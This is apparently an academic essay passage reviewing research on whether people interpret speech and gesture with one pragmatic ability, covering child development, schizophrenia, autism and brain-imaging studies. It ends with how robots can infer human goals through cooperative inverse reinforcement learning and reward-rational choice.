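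Other uses of pointing take years longer to understand. Children begin to interpret deceptive pointing only from the age of five, according to work discussed in *Simple and Complex Extralinguistic Communicative Acts* (Bosco, Sacco and colleagues, 2004). The movement is the same, so the inference needed to understand the deception must account for most of the delay.

Bara's group in Turin, which includes Bosco and her colleagues, has studied this kind of difficulty with both words and gestures. In their theory, people understand a communicative act by connecting it with a plan they share with the communicator, such as having a family dinner. An act is simple if it connects with the plan immediately, and complex if the audience has to supply further steps. Children under three answer "Would you like to sit down?" as easily as "What is your name?", but struggle to see that "It's raining" turns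 down a proposal to play outside. If the number of steps determines the difficulty, the same contrast should appear with gestures.

Bosco and colleagues showed 300 children aged five to eight and a half short videos in which two people communicated only by gesture. Each child watched four sincere, four deceitful and four ironic scenes and explained what the person had meant. In one sincere scene, Ann beckons Bob to dinner with her head. In the simple version he nods, and in the complex version he puts his hand on his stomach to show he is hungry, so the child has to infer that he is coming. In a deceitful scene, a boy whose mother wants to know who broke the lamp either spreads his arms to deny it or holds up a book as if he had been reading. In an ironic scene, a man who has just tasted disgusting soup either licks his lips or holds out his plate for more.

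| Age | Sincere, simple | Sincere, complex | Deceitful, simple | Deceitful, complex | Ironic, simple | Ironic, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5½ | 67% | 50% | 70% | 42% | 37% | 34% |
| 6½ to 7 | 79% | 65% | 83% | 53% | 56% | 39% |
| 8 to 8½ | 86% | 68% | 83% | 56% | 64% | 46% |

Complex gestures were harder to understand than simple ones in every comparison except irony among the youngest children, who understood few ironic gestures of either kind. Bosco and Bucciarelli had found the same difference for speech in children aged about six and a half to ten.

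A shared order of difficulty is weak evidence for a shared ability, because longer chains of reasoning would be harder even if the two abilities were separate. The number of steps also can't explain all the differences in difficulty, since simple deceits were as easy as simple sincere acts while simple ironies were much harder. The group's other explanation for irony is that the audience must notice a conflict between the act and what both people know.

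A study by Bucciarelli, Colle and Bara (2003) gives more direct evidence on whether the abilities develop together. They presented spoken and gestural versions of the same kinds of act to children aged two and a half to seven. Bosco and colleagues report that children in each age group understood each kind of act equally well in speech and in gesture. Separate abilities could also produce this result, but they would have to develop at the same rate over several years and for several kinds of act.

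Verbuk and Shultz (2010), in *Acquisition of relevance implicatures*, obtained a different result with children aged five to eight. Relevance implicatures are inferences like the one from "I have to work" to "I am not going to the party". Kasher attributes them to general rationality, which people also use for non-linguistic reasoning. Verbuk and Shultz reasoned that if he is right, children should do as well on these implicatures as on non-linguistic inferences with a parallel structure, but the children did significantly better on the non-linguistic inferences. They conclude that implicatures belong to language, and that children's main challenge is working out what a seemingly irrelevant remark contributes to a conversation.

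Kasher could accept the finding without giving up his theory. A child may have the general reasoning ability but lack some of the linguistic knowledge she needs to apply it to a remark. Verbuk and Shultz predicted the difference because they thought implicatures have such additional linguistic requirements, but a shared ability would have to meet these too. Children's performance also depends heavily on the task. Schulze, Grassmann and Tomasello (2013) had children give a puppet what it wanted, and found that even three-year-olds understood indirectly relevant replies.

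Kampa and Papafragou found the reverse order in their experiments, with children succeeding with speech before they succeeded with drawings. This suggests that inferences from language don't simply develop later than others. The results make more sense if children apply similar reasoning in each medium once they can handle its particular demands. However, different groups of children took part in each experiment, and neither experiment compared speech with communicative gesture.

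### Spelke's claim that the expectations come from speech

Spelke's account would explain why speech might come first. In *What Babies Know* (2022), she argues that infants have one system for goals, which leads them to expect efficient action, and another for social partners, and that the two compete for attention and can't work together at first. Learning a language lets infants combine the two, so they come to expect speakers to be economical, informative and relevant. On this view, infants should have no such expectations about gestures until language has connected the systems. A version of the wide hypothesis could still become true later, because the expectations about speakers may grow out of those about efficient action.

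Her critics reply that infants have expectations about communication well before they are a year old. In an experiment by Vouloumanos, Martin and Onishi (2014), six-month-olds saw a woman repeatedly play with one of two toys. She then appeared behind a small window, unable to reach the toys, while a second person sat within reach of both. When she turned to the second person and said "koba", a made-up word, the infants looked longer if that person picked up the toy she hadn't preferred. They showed no such difference when she coughed. Neff and Martin (2023) replicated the finding and reported that infants have this expectation only if the two people are face to face.

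These infants seem to treat an unknown word as a request and use the woman's earlier actions to work out what she wants. But the signal was a word, and six-month-olds have heard a lot of speech, so Spelke could say they had learned what to expect from speakers. Demonstrations by hand are harder for her to explain. Futó, Téglás and colleagues (2010) showed ten-month-olds a hand operating two unfamiliar objects in different ways. When a voice first addressed the infants in baby talk, they behaved as if they expected two objects behind a screen, even though nobody had named either. They didn't when they heard a mechanical sound instead. The findings with exchanges of tones also involve no words.

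The critics also argue that language explains such expectations poorly, because being able to combine words doesn't by itself lead a child to expect relevance from a speaker. And if the language faculty contains a principle of relevance from the start, it is puzzling that infants apply that principle to gestures. The critics propose that humans have an innate readiness to expect relevance from any communicative act. The infant findings support their claim that these expectations appear early, but the expectations could still come from a system separate from the one for practical goals, as several infant researchers believe. Tomasello's proposed order, from pointing to speech, holds up better in this debate than the wide hypothesis does.

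### Whether people who are good at one are good at the other

Even for speech, pragmatic competence may not be a single ability. Floyd, Jouravlev and colleagues (2025), in *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*, had 776 people complete an eight-hour series of tasks on non-literal language, then looked for groups of tasks on which the same people tended to do well or badly. They found three components: following social conventions, extracting meaning from intonation, and reasoning about causes from knowledge of the world.

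MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters* describes the 20 tasks. Understanding indirect requests and irony depended on social conventions. An intonation task might use "I wanted blue and black socks", where stress on "black" implies that somebody forgot the black ones. The researchers found the three groups of tasks in data from about 400 people, and again in a second sample of similar size. Differences in general intelligence and hearing did not explain the groups.

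This counts against the narrow version if that version means that one undivided skill interprets every utterance and gesture. But it doesn't show that people divide communication by medium, because none of the tasks tested gesture. Two of the components could easily work in both media. If a man answers an invitation to play squash by showing his bandaged leg, an observer needs to know what such injuries prevent, just as she would if he had said "I've hurt my leg". Understanding a thumbs up over a burnt dinner takes the same social knowledge as understanding the remark "Lovely dinner". If tests of gesture fell into these groups, people would have several pragmatic abilities that each work in both media. If they formed a separate group, the narrow version would be hard to defend.

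Studies of this kind also detect only the abilities in which people differ. Suppose all healthy adults are equally good at inferring why a speaker chose her words, but some know more about social conventions than others. Their scores would then vary with their knowledge, and the statistics would not reveal the inference they all make.

Among preschool children, some verbal inferences seem to vary together. In *An individual differences perspective on pragmatic abilities in the preschool years*, Bohn, Tessler and colleagues (2023) tested 228 German-speaking children aged three to five. In one task, children saw two lunch boxes, the first with only an orange and the second with an orange and an apple. A cartoon animal asked for the one with the orange, and children who expected it to be informative chose the first box. In another task, children heard a new word and saw a familiar and an unfamiliar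 object. Children usually take the new word to name the unfamiliar object, perhaps because they expect the animal to use the familiar word for the familiar object.

In a study of 54 of the children, scores on three tasks that required comparing what the animal said with what it might have said correlated at 0.33 to 0.49. These tasks were also related in a further study of 126 children. Bohn and colleagues then used a rational speech act model to trace the differences between children to a single underlying pragmatic ability. However, the new-word task correlated even more strongly, at 0.60, with a card-sorting game in which children had to stop following an old rule. The pragmatic tasks may therefore be related partly because they all require children to suppress a first response. General reasoning is a less likely explanation, because the pragmatic tasks weren't related to a test of analogies.

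Bohn and colleagues also tested whether each task ranked the children in a similar order when they took it again, usually two days later. Most tasks did, but one that used a scene of objects hanging in trees, closely resembling Bohn and Frank's two tables, did not. Its two sets of scores correlated at only 0.21, but the correlation rose to 0.69 after the researchers replaced the scene with simpler pictures. A task that ranks children almost at random can't show whether those who interpret words well also interpret pointing well.

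In *Different linguistic and socio-cognitive predictors of pragmatics across modalities in 5–6-year-olds*, Pronina, Bambini and colleagues use "modalities" to mean producing and understanding language, not speech and gesture. They tested 69 children who spoke Catalan and Spanish. Children who understood emotions better were better at producing speech acts, while those who did better on a false belief test understood more metaphors. Pragmatic skill may therefore divide between producing and understanding language, as well as by the kind of knowledge required. A fair comparison of speech with gesture has to keep both constant.

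### Testing the same patients with words and gestures

The Assessment Battery for Communication, which the Turin group developed for clinical use, allows such a comparison. In its linguistic scale, participants watch videos of actors speaking and reply in words. In its extralinguistic scale, the actors use only gestures, and participants reply with gestures. Each scale has a comprehension part and a production part, each with four sincere, four deceitful and four ironic acts. In one gestural item, an actor rubs his arms as if cold, looks at an open window and makes a closing movement with his hands. The participant has to understand that he wants someone to close it.

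Bosco, Berardinelli and Parola (2019), in *The Ability of Patients With Schizophrenia to Comprehend and Produce Sincere, Deceitful*, gave both scales to 32 people with schizophrenia and 32 healthy people matched for age, sex and education. They excluded patients with severe language or cognitive problems. The table gives the average proportion of correct answers.

| | Patients, speech | Controls, speech | Patients, gesture | Controls, gesture |
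|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding sincere acts | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Understanding deceit | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Understanding irony | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Producing sincere acts | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Producing deceit | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Producing irony | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

In both speech and gesture, the patients did reliably worse than the controls on everything except understanding sincere acts. One would expect this if schizophrenia impairs an ability that speech and gesture both require. But the patients also did worse on tests of attention, intelligence, memory, planning and theory of mind, any of which might lower both sets of scores. Within the patient group, differences in attention, intelligence and executive functions didn't significantly predict how well people communicated, though 32 patients are too few to rule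 out a moderate effect. Bosco and colleagues compared group averages, which can't show whether the patients who had most trouble with speech also had most trouble with gesture.

Theory of mind predicted some of the patients' scores for speech (understanding deceit, and producing deceitful and sincere acts) but none of their scores for gesture. This may mean that people rely on theory of mind more for words than for gestures, which the narrow version gives no reason to expect. But the theory of mind tests included verbal stories, so language skill could explain why they predicted speech scores. Theory of mind also did not predict how well patients understood irony in either medium, although irony is often said to depend on it.

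The evidence on autism is harder to interpret. Kotila, Tohka and colleagues gave six of the gestural items to 19 autistic adults and 19 controls of similar intelligence in *Neural-level associations of non-verbal pragmatic comprehension in young Finnish autistic adults* (2021). The median score was 0.83 in the autistic group and 1.00 among the controls, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Scores varied more in the autistic group, and two autistic participants scored lower than any control. The groups differed most on the item about the open window, which 53 per cent of the autistic participants understood, compared with 89 per cent of the controls. People with more autistic traits also took longer to answer. Some autistic adults evidently find such gestures difficult, but the study had no spoken items, so it can't show whether they have the same difficulty with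 speech.

### What a double dissociation would show

Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations to decide whether two abilities are separate. Here, one patient would miss what people imply in speech but understand the same implications in gesture, and another would show the reverse. The patient who fails with speech must still understand what the sentences literally mean, and the one who fails with gesture must still recognise what the movements depict. Otherwise the problem may lie in language or perception rather than in working out what the communicator means.

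A single patient who fails only with gesture would be less informative. In the schizophrenia study, healthy people scored 0.86 for understanding spoken irony and 0.75 for gestural irony, so the gestures were harder. Slight damage to a shared ability might lower a patient's score for gesture while leaving the score for speech in the normal range. Such damage can't explain a patient who fails only with speech, so researchers need both patients.

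Because left-hemisphere damage often impairs language, Cutica, Bucciarelli and Bara (2006) used communication by gesture alone to compare patients with damage to the left or right hemisphere. Those with left-hemisphere damage retained more of their ability to communicate this way. Right-hemisphere damage can also make it hard to understand metaphors, proverbs and jokes in speech. A defender of the narrow version can therefore say that right-hemisphere damage weakens one ability that both speech and gesture require, while left-hemisphere damage disrupts language and leaves more of that ability intact. So the contrast between these groups is not the double dissociation that would refute the narrow version.

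Later results from stroke patients show a less clear difference between the hemispheres. In *Pragmatic Communication Deficit and Functional Outcome in Patients with Right- and Left-Brain*, Spaccavento, Caliendo and colleagues (2024) tested 15 people with left-hemisphere damage and seven with right-hemisphere damage, mostly on their use of language. The groups differed significantly on only one pragmatic subtest, interpreting indirect speech acts, where the left-hemisphere group did worse. With only seven people in one group, the study could easily have missed other differences.

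Several of the patients' pragmatic scores correlated with how well they produced and understood pantomimes of using objects. This appears to link speech and gesture in the same individuals, but the comprehension test didn't require patients to work out why anyone would mime an action. They only had to recognise the action, as one recognises a word, and choose the matching picture from three.

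## What brain studies show about speech and gesture

Brain imaging lets researchers check whether the same areas become active when healthy people interpret sentences and when they interpret gestures. Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks a few millimetres across, and researchers compare the activity in each voxel between two tasks. The results therefore depend on the comparison task as well as the task being studied.

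A few brain areas come up repeatedly because they tend to become active when people think about other minds. The medial prefrontal cortex is behind the forehead, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the precuneus is further back on the inner surface of each hemisphere. The temporoparietal junction is above and behind each ear, next to a groove called the posterior superior temporal sulcus.

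### One network for sentences and gestures

Enrici and colleagues scanned 24 Italian adults as they followed comic-strip stories. After seeing the three pictures in each story, participants chose the more plausible of two endings. In one story, a man either says "Please sit down" to someone or gestures toward a chair. In the right ending the other person sits down, and in the wrong one he leaves the room. In the control stories, one object physically affected another, and either a sentence described the cause or a picture showed it.

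The design crossed intention (communicative or physical cause) with medium (sentence or picture) and used 22 stories for each of the four combinations. The first two pictures were the same in both media, so the same message appeared in the same context. The gestures were emblems, which have a settled meaning. Participants read the sentences and saw drawings of the gestures, so they didn't hear anyone speak or see a hand move. They averaged more than 21 correct endings out of 22 in every condition.

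| Comparison | Areas with more activity |
|---|---|
| Communication compared with physical causes, in both media | Medial prefrontal cortex, precuneus, and the temporoparietal junction and posterior superior temporal sulcus on both sides |
| Sentences compared with pictures | Mainly language areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes |
| Pictures compared with sentences | Areas on both sides that deal with touch, movement and the sight of motion |
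| A larger effect of communication in one medium than in the other | Two areas of visual cortex, for written messages only |

The last row is the most direct test of whether the medium matters. For each voxel, Enrici and colleagues calculated

(sentence with a message − sentence about a physical cause) − (gesture − picture of a physical cause)

A brain area used to infer intentions only from sentences would show a large first difference and a second one near zero. The researchers found such an effect only in visual cortex, perhaps because participants had to imagine the interaction when they read a message but saw it in a drawing in the gesture version of the story. They call this explanation speculative because they hadn't predicted the effect.

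They conclude that sentences and gestures reach a common intention-processing network by separate routes. In 2017, the group followed up by modelling how activity in one brain area influences activity in another. According to a later review by Enrici and colleagues, information seemed to reach the network from the left inferior frontal gyrus, part of the lower frontal lobe, when the message was linguistic, and from the matching area on the right when it was a gesture.

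### What the overlap leaves open

The control stories contained no intentions, so an area might belong to the common network because it processes communicative intentions, because it processes intentions of any kind, or because it responds to people. Stories in which one person helps another without being asked would have been a stricter control.

Overlap also doesn't show that an area does the same thing with words and gestures. Schippers, Gazzola and colleagues point out in *Playing Charades in the fMRI* (2009) that a single voxel can contain two intermingled groups of neurons that are active in different tasks. Enrici and colleagues smoothed their images over about 8 millimetres and combined the results of 24 people. If each person had one area for sentences and another right beside it for gestures, the group map could show a single area for both.

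The missing interaction also does not prove that the network responded equally to the two media. Researchers who test thousands of voxels have to set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so they can easily miss a modest difference.

Participants saw every story in both media, so they might have remembered the words when they saw the gesture. Enrici and colleagues checked this by analysing only the first half of the experiment, before any story had reappeared, and found no important differences. But an emblem can bring the equivalent words to mind even the first time, and participants needed little inference to choose between only two endings. The study is good evidence that simple, conventional messages engage many of the same brain areas in both media, but weaker evidence about improvised gestures and implicatures, where people have to infer much more.

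### Private intentions and ordinary action

The same group had earlier used similar comic strips to compare communication with other intentional behaviour, a comparison the wide version requires. They found that the network grew as the intention became more social.

| Intention | Example | Areas involved |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Changing a broken light bulb in order to read | Right temporoparietal junction and precuneus |
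| Social, but for a later occasion | Preparing a romantic dinner for someone who is not there | The same two, plus medial prefrontal cortex |
| Communicative | Asking someone for a glass of water | All of these, plus left temporoparietal junction |

The number of people in the picture doesn't explain the difference, because only the smaller network responded when two characters pursued separate aims, such as one baiting a fishing hook while the other sunbathed.

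Enrici and colleagues take these results to mean that communication involves a dedicated network with its own principles, which fits Sperber and Wilson's view. A defender of the wide version can answer that private and communicative intentions share two areas, and that the others become active because the observer has more to work out. To understand a request for water, the observer has to consider what one person wants another to think and do. Knowing which areas are active isn't enough to determine whether the observer is using a different procedure or applying the same one to a harder problem.

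Other work that Enrici and colleagues review also suggests that the smaller network may not be a fixed limit. Robert Spunt and colleagues showed people videos of ordinary actions and asked them to describe how the person was doing something (flipping pages), what the person was doing (reading a book) or why (to gain knowledge). Activity in the areas associated with theory of mind increased as people moved from how to why. In this and related experiments, those areas included the medial prefrontal cortex, which the comic strips had engaged only for social intentions. In the comic strips, the reason for changing a light bulb (to read) may have been too obvious to make anyone think about it. These findings support the wide version more than the comic strips do, although participants who have to describe a reason may think about it differently from someone who just watches.

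### Charades and other communication games

Guessing a word in charades takes more interpretation than recognizing a drawing of a familiar emblem. Schippers and colleagues scanned 12 couples as they took turns playing the game. One partner mimed each of 14 words, such as "nutcracker" or "ride a bike", for 90 seconds, with straps holding the upper arms still. The other then watched the recordings and tried to guess the words. On another day, participants watched the same recordings again without having to guess. The analysis excluded four of the 24 participants because they had moved too much.

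The guessers chose the right word 86 per cent of the time, but their medial prefrontal cortex was no more active than when they looked at the fixation cross shown between trials. Its activity also stayed at or below that baseline when people mimed and when they watched without guessing. Activity in the precuneus, another part of the common network, fell below the baseline in all three conditions. The right temporoparietal junction was active when people guessed or watched, but the researchers found no reliable response there when people mimed.

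The choice of baseline may explain much of the conflict. Schippers and colleagues acknowledge that the medial prefrontal cortex can be quite active during rest, perhaps because people think about themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that its activity is 10 at rest, 6 during a puzzle about physical causes and 9 when someone interprets a gesture. Comparing gestures with puzzles would show an increase of 3, while comparing them with rest would show a decrease of 1, even though the activity during gestures is the same in both comparisons.

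However, Schippers and colleagues also found no extra activity there when they compared guessing with watching, which doesn't involve the resting baseline. Some participants said they had found it hard not to interpret the mimes even when they were only supposed to watch, so this comparison may have missed a real difference. A guesser also has less to infer than the neighbour at the dinner table. He already knows that his partner is communicating and wants him to name an object or action, so he only has to work out which one. The neighbour has to decide whether the diner is asking for the bottle or warning him about it. The charades results therefore cast doubt on the idea that every communicative gesture engages the whole network, but they don't show that people work out someone's purpose differently from speech than from gesture.

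Miming, guessing and watching all engaged the putative mirror neuron system, a set of areas that are active both when people handle objects and when they see others do so. These areas connect communicative gesture with instrumental action, but mostly at the level of how a hand moves. In the studies by Spunt and colleagues, asking why someone acted engaged different areas.

*Theory of Mind and the brain substrates of direct and indirect communicative* (Tomasello, Boux and Pulvermüller, 2025) reviews two other games that help to separate communication from language. (The first author is Rosario Tomasello, not the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello.) In a game like Taboo, where a player describes a word for a partner to guess, activity in areas including the medial prefrontal cortex and left temporoparietal junction depended on whether the partner already knew the word. In the other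 game, where a player moved a shape around a grid to show a partner the target location, the right posterior superior temporal sulcus was active and played a causal role. Players of the grid game had no words or conventional gestures to rely on, yet they used an area that also belongs to the network for sentences and emblems. Different researchers ran the two games with different comparisons, so the difference between the areas they report can't be attributed to the medium.

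### Language areas and pragmatic skill

Language areas may do more than pass words on to a system that interprets intentions. In *Neural basis of understanding communicative actions*, Möttönen, Farmer and Watkins (2016) showed hand movements based on British Sign Language to 16 people who didn't know any sign language. For the first scan, they told participants only to look for repeated movements. They then revealed that the movements were signs, taught the meanings of some and scanned the participants again.

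The inferior frontal gyrus, which includes a classic language area on the left, did not respond to the movements in the first scan, but in the second it responded on both sides, even to signs whose meaning the participants had not learned. Signs with known meanings produced even more activity in parts of the left hemisphere, including areas that support language.

Since the movements hadn't changed, the difference must have come from what people knew about them. Möttönen and colleagues suggest that the inferior frontal gyrus helps people understand that someone intends to communicate. But 13 of the 16 participants said they had tried to guess what some of the untaught signs meant, so the activity may come from searching for a meaning or a word. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that this area is only an entry point to the network.

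Evelina Fedorenko's group has studied how the brain's language and theory of mind networks work together. *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind* (Forbes Schieche, Mahal and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's meta-analysis of ten kinds of non-literal language task, such as understanding indirect requests. The meta-analysis identified six clusters of activity in the left hemisphere, most of them within one of the two networks. Another of the group's studies found that activity in the two networks tends to rise and fall together even at rest. These results make it plausible that people use both networks to understand a speaker, but they don't show what the language network contributes when someone only points. Enrici and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues that comes closer to addressing this. It found that symbolic gestures and spoken phrases with the same meaning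 both engaged the left inferior frontal cortex and the posterior temporal cortex. That suggests a shared system for meanings, which people could have whether or not they infer intentions from speech and gesture in the same way.

The kind of implicature may matter too. Some inferences depend on particular words, as when people infer "not all" from "some", while others depend on a whole remark in its context. In work by Feng, Yu and Zhou, cited by Forbes Schieche and colleagues, both kinds engaged the language network to a similar extent, but only the inferences from context engaged theory-of-mind areas. This fits the theory that grammar supplies the "not all", but it also fits the simpler idea that people have drawn this inference so often that they no longer need to think about the speaker.

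Forbes Schieche and colleagues argue that some pragmatic processing takes place outside both networks. They scanned people who had scored either high on two pragmatic tests or low on both. In one test, people judged from tone of voice whether a speaker wanted a response. In the other, they described objects to an imagined listener who might not know the usual word. An earlier analysis of the same people had found two areas that responded more strongly to indirect replies in the high scorers than in the low scorers. One was in the left parietal lobe, and the other was in the upper part of the precuneus, mostly outside the part linked to theory of mind.

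The new analysis used seven minutes of scanning at rest to measure how closely activity in different brain areas rose and fell together. In the main sample of 51 people, the correlation between the two areas averaged 0.42 in high scorers and 0.32 in low scorers. Connections within the theory of mind network did not differ reliably between the groups, and a Bayesian test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

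The difference between the groups is fragile. Its p-value was 0.041, but 0.16 after correction for four comparisons. Forbes Schieche and colleagues argue that they didn't need the correction because they had predicted the result, but they based the prediction on a pilot with eight people from the same dataset. They had also picked the two areas because these distinguished the same groups in the earlier analysis. Theory of mind could also be essential to pragmatics without its connections distinguishing the groups, if everyone in the study relied on it equally. The results are a reason not to equate pragmatic competence with theory of mind, but the narrow version doesn't require them to be the same. None of the tests used gestures, so any specialised pragmatic system could still serve both speech and gesture.

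### Requests, promises and names

Another complication is that "communicative intention" covers acts as different as naming an object and promising to fetch it. Tomasello, Boux and Pulvermüller review experiments that keep the words the same and change what the speaker uses them to do. For instance, "You will analyze the survey data this week" can be a request in one context and a reply to a question in another.

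In the study that used this sentence, requests produced more activity than replies in the medial prefrontal cortex and both temporoparietal junctions. Promises to do the analysis also differed from replies, and both requests and promises engaged motor areas more than replies did. Tomasello and colleagues suggest that requests and promises involve richer assumptions about what each person wants and will do, and that motor areas respond to the action that should follow.

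Indirect remarks also tend to engage the brain areas for theory of mind more than direct ones. However, many experiments compared an indirect request or refusal with a direct statement, so either the indirectness or the type of act could explain the difference. One team tried to separate these two factors by using magnetic pulses to alter activity in the right temporoparietal junction. Without the pulses, participants took longer to understand indirect remarks than direct ones. The pulses removed this delay for indirect acceptances and refusals of offers, but not for indirect statements. So this area seems to affect how people understand some kinds of indirect act but not others.

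A comparison of speech with gesture could therefore be misleading if the spoken items were mostly statements and the gestures mostly requests. Enrici and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same messages in both media. But they averaged over all the messages, so they couldn't tell whether the common network distinguishes between kinds of message.

In *Neurophysiological evidence for rapid processing of verbal and gestural information in understanding*, Tomasello, Kim and colleagues (2019) measured how soon the brain distinguishes naming an object from requesting it. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp and shows when something happens much more precisely than fMRI does. Participants saw a written word for an object together with a hand. A pointing hand meant the person was naming the object, and an open hand held out to receive something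 meant she was requesting it.

Brain responses to naming and requesting began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the word and gesture appeared. When participants saw the gestures alone, the difference began at about 210 milliseconds. The 150-millisecond difference is a problem for theories in which people first work out the grammar and literal meaning of an utterance, and only after about 400 milliseconds consider what the speaker is doing with it.

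The word must have influenced how the brain processed the gesture, because the hands were the same with and without it. People evidently combine speech and gesture early, before they finish interpreting each one. But an early difference shows only that the brain has told the two displays apart, which it could do by recognising a familiar combination of word and gesture. Two separate abilities could also exchange information this quickly.

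### Testing for a shared code

A more decisive study would test whether the brain represents a particular intention the same way in speech and gesture. Researchers could use a classifier, a program that learns to distinguish two conditions from the pattern of activity across many voxels. They would train it on spoken messages and test it on gestures in the same people. If it could then identify which gestures were requests, the patterns for speech and gesture would have to have something in common.

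The messages being compared would need to prompt the same action. Requests engage motor areas, so a classifier that separates them from statements might detect only that the listener is preparing to act. A better comparison would be between a request for a bottle and a warning that the bottle is about to fall, since both make the listener reach for it. Improvised gestures would be better than emblems because participants would be less likely to translate them into set phrases. If the classifier failed to generalise between speech and gesture, that result would be informative only if the classifier could distinguish the same intentions within each medium.

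To test the wide version, researchers would also need to study ordinary actions. A diner might want a bottle to drink from it or to clear the table, and she could ask for it, point to it or fetch it herself. If the wide version is right, a classifier trained on her requests should recognise the same purpose when she reaches for the bottle without speaking.

Even success would show only that people represent the conclusions of both inferences in the same way. They could still reach those conclusions by different procedures, just as one person can calculate 12 times 15 and another can remember that it is 180. To investigate the procedure, researchers could change the alternatives open to the communicator, as in the scene with two tables. When the speaker turns freely to the second table, the listener should become more confident about what the speaker wants, but not when a screen hides the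 first table from the speaker. Researchers could build the same contrast into spoken messages by varying whether the speaker knows about an alternative she could have mentioned. The case for a shared procedure would be much stronger if activity in one area followed the predicted change in confidence for both words and gestures, and if disrupting that area impaired both inferences.

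## How an artificial agent should combine words and behaviour

Engineers could conclude from the research on people that an artificial agent should treat its user as a planner who may spread a single message over words, gestures and practical actions. They could also conclude that the agent should have one system for interpreting all three, because people interpret them with one ability.

Evidence of what people do is enough to support the conclusion about the user, and that evidence is plentiful. A diner reaches along a curved path so that a helper can see which bottle she wants. The students tested by Yun and colleagues chose a word partly based on how far each player would have to walk. An agent has to handle such behaviour whether it comes from one ability or several.

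The conclusion about architecture depends on two weaker claims. One is that people use a single procedure, which brain scans and patient studies haven't established. The other is that a procedure that suits people also suits machines. The mathematics determines the right answer but not the program that computes it, as with Kasher's computer that calculates pi. A unified system might still work better, perhaps because it could learn about gesture from examples of speech, but engineers would have to compare machines to find out.

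### Learning what someone wants when she is trying to help

Inverse reinforcement learning lets a machine infer a person's reward function from her behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much she wants it, so the method is inverse planning with a richer description of the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using this method to make robots helpful. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without wanting coffee itself. The method also assumes that she is making coffee as efficiently as she can, which is a poor way to teach. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

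They propose a game for two players, a person and a robot ("robot" here covers any artificial agent):

1. The person knows θ, which describes what she wants. The robot has only a prior over possible values of θ.
2. On each turn both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the two actions.
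4. The robot updates its belief about θ and the game continues.

The person teaches and the robot learns because their shared reward grows when the robot understands her, not because either is rewarded separately for doing so. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) note in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that this is why the method is called cooperative.

A small example shows why a person watched by a robot should depart from efficient behaviour. She first makes two office supplies, and then the robot works alone. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

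Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then concludes that she is roughly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

She should do this whenever 1 + 50 exceeds (2 + 90)(1 − θ), which means θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that an ordinary demonstration isn't always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects one.

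They also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive one visited other good areas too. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the instructive demonstrations left the robot with a better estimate of the rewards and better later performance. Teaching worked best when the robot expected its teacher to be somewhat unreliable, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfection predicts the same path for many different rewards and can't tell them apart.

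Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person and the robot both act optimally, the robot can choose its actions using only the current state and its belief about θ. Everything the person has said and done matters only through that belief. So the robot has to combine her words and actions into one estimate of what she wants, but separate components could interpret them. The proof assumes that the two have agreed on their strategies beforehand, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

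### Instructions, corrections and demonstrations as choices

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning describes the situation, but a robot also needs to know how strongly each kind of behaviour bears on what the person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one recipe for all of them. The robot first asks what else she could have done. It then works out what each option would mean for its own movements, because it can evaluate movements but can't directly evaluate a sentence or a push. The probability that she chooses option c is

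P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where r is her reward function, ψ(c) is the robot movement that c stands for, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. If c fits several movements, the robot averages their rewards.

| What the person does | What else she could have done | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Carried it out in any other way | The movement she showed |
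| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it differently | The robot's planned movement, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Nothing | Stopping there, rather than carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Given any other instruction the robot can interpret | Every movement that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
| Punishes the robot | Rewarded it | The movement she had expected, rather than the one she saw |
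| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Left the room in some other state | The past movements that could have left it that way |

A robot told "Do not go into the water" can satisfy the literal instruction by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still could have said so. Suppose there are only two instructions, "Do not go into the water" and "Stay there", and only two dry options, standing still and taking a dry path to the goal. The person gets a reward of 1 if the robot does what she has in mind and 0 if it doesn't. The instruction about water fits both options, so its expected reward is 0.5 whichever one she wants. "Stay there" gives her a reward of 1 if she wants the robot to stay and 0 if she wants it at the goal.

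With β = 1, she mentions the water 62 per cent of the time if she wants the robot to reach the goal, and 38 per cent of the time if she wants it to stay. If both were equally likely beforehand, the robot should now give the goal a probability of 0.62. With β = 4 the figure rises to 0.88. (The numbers are illustrative.)

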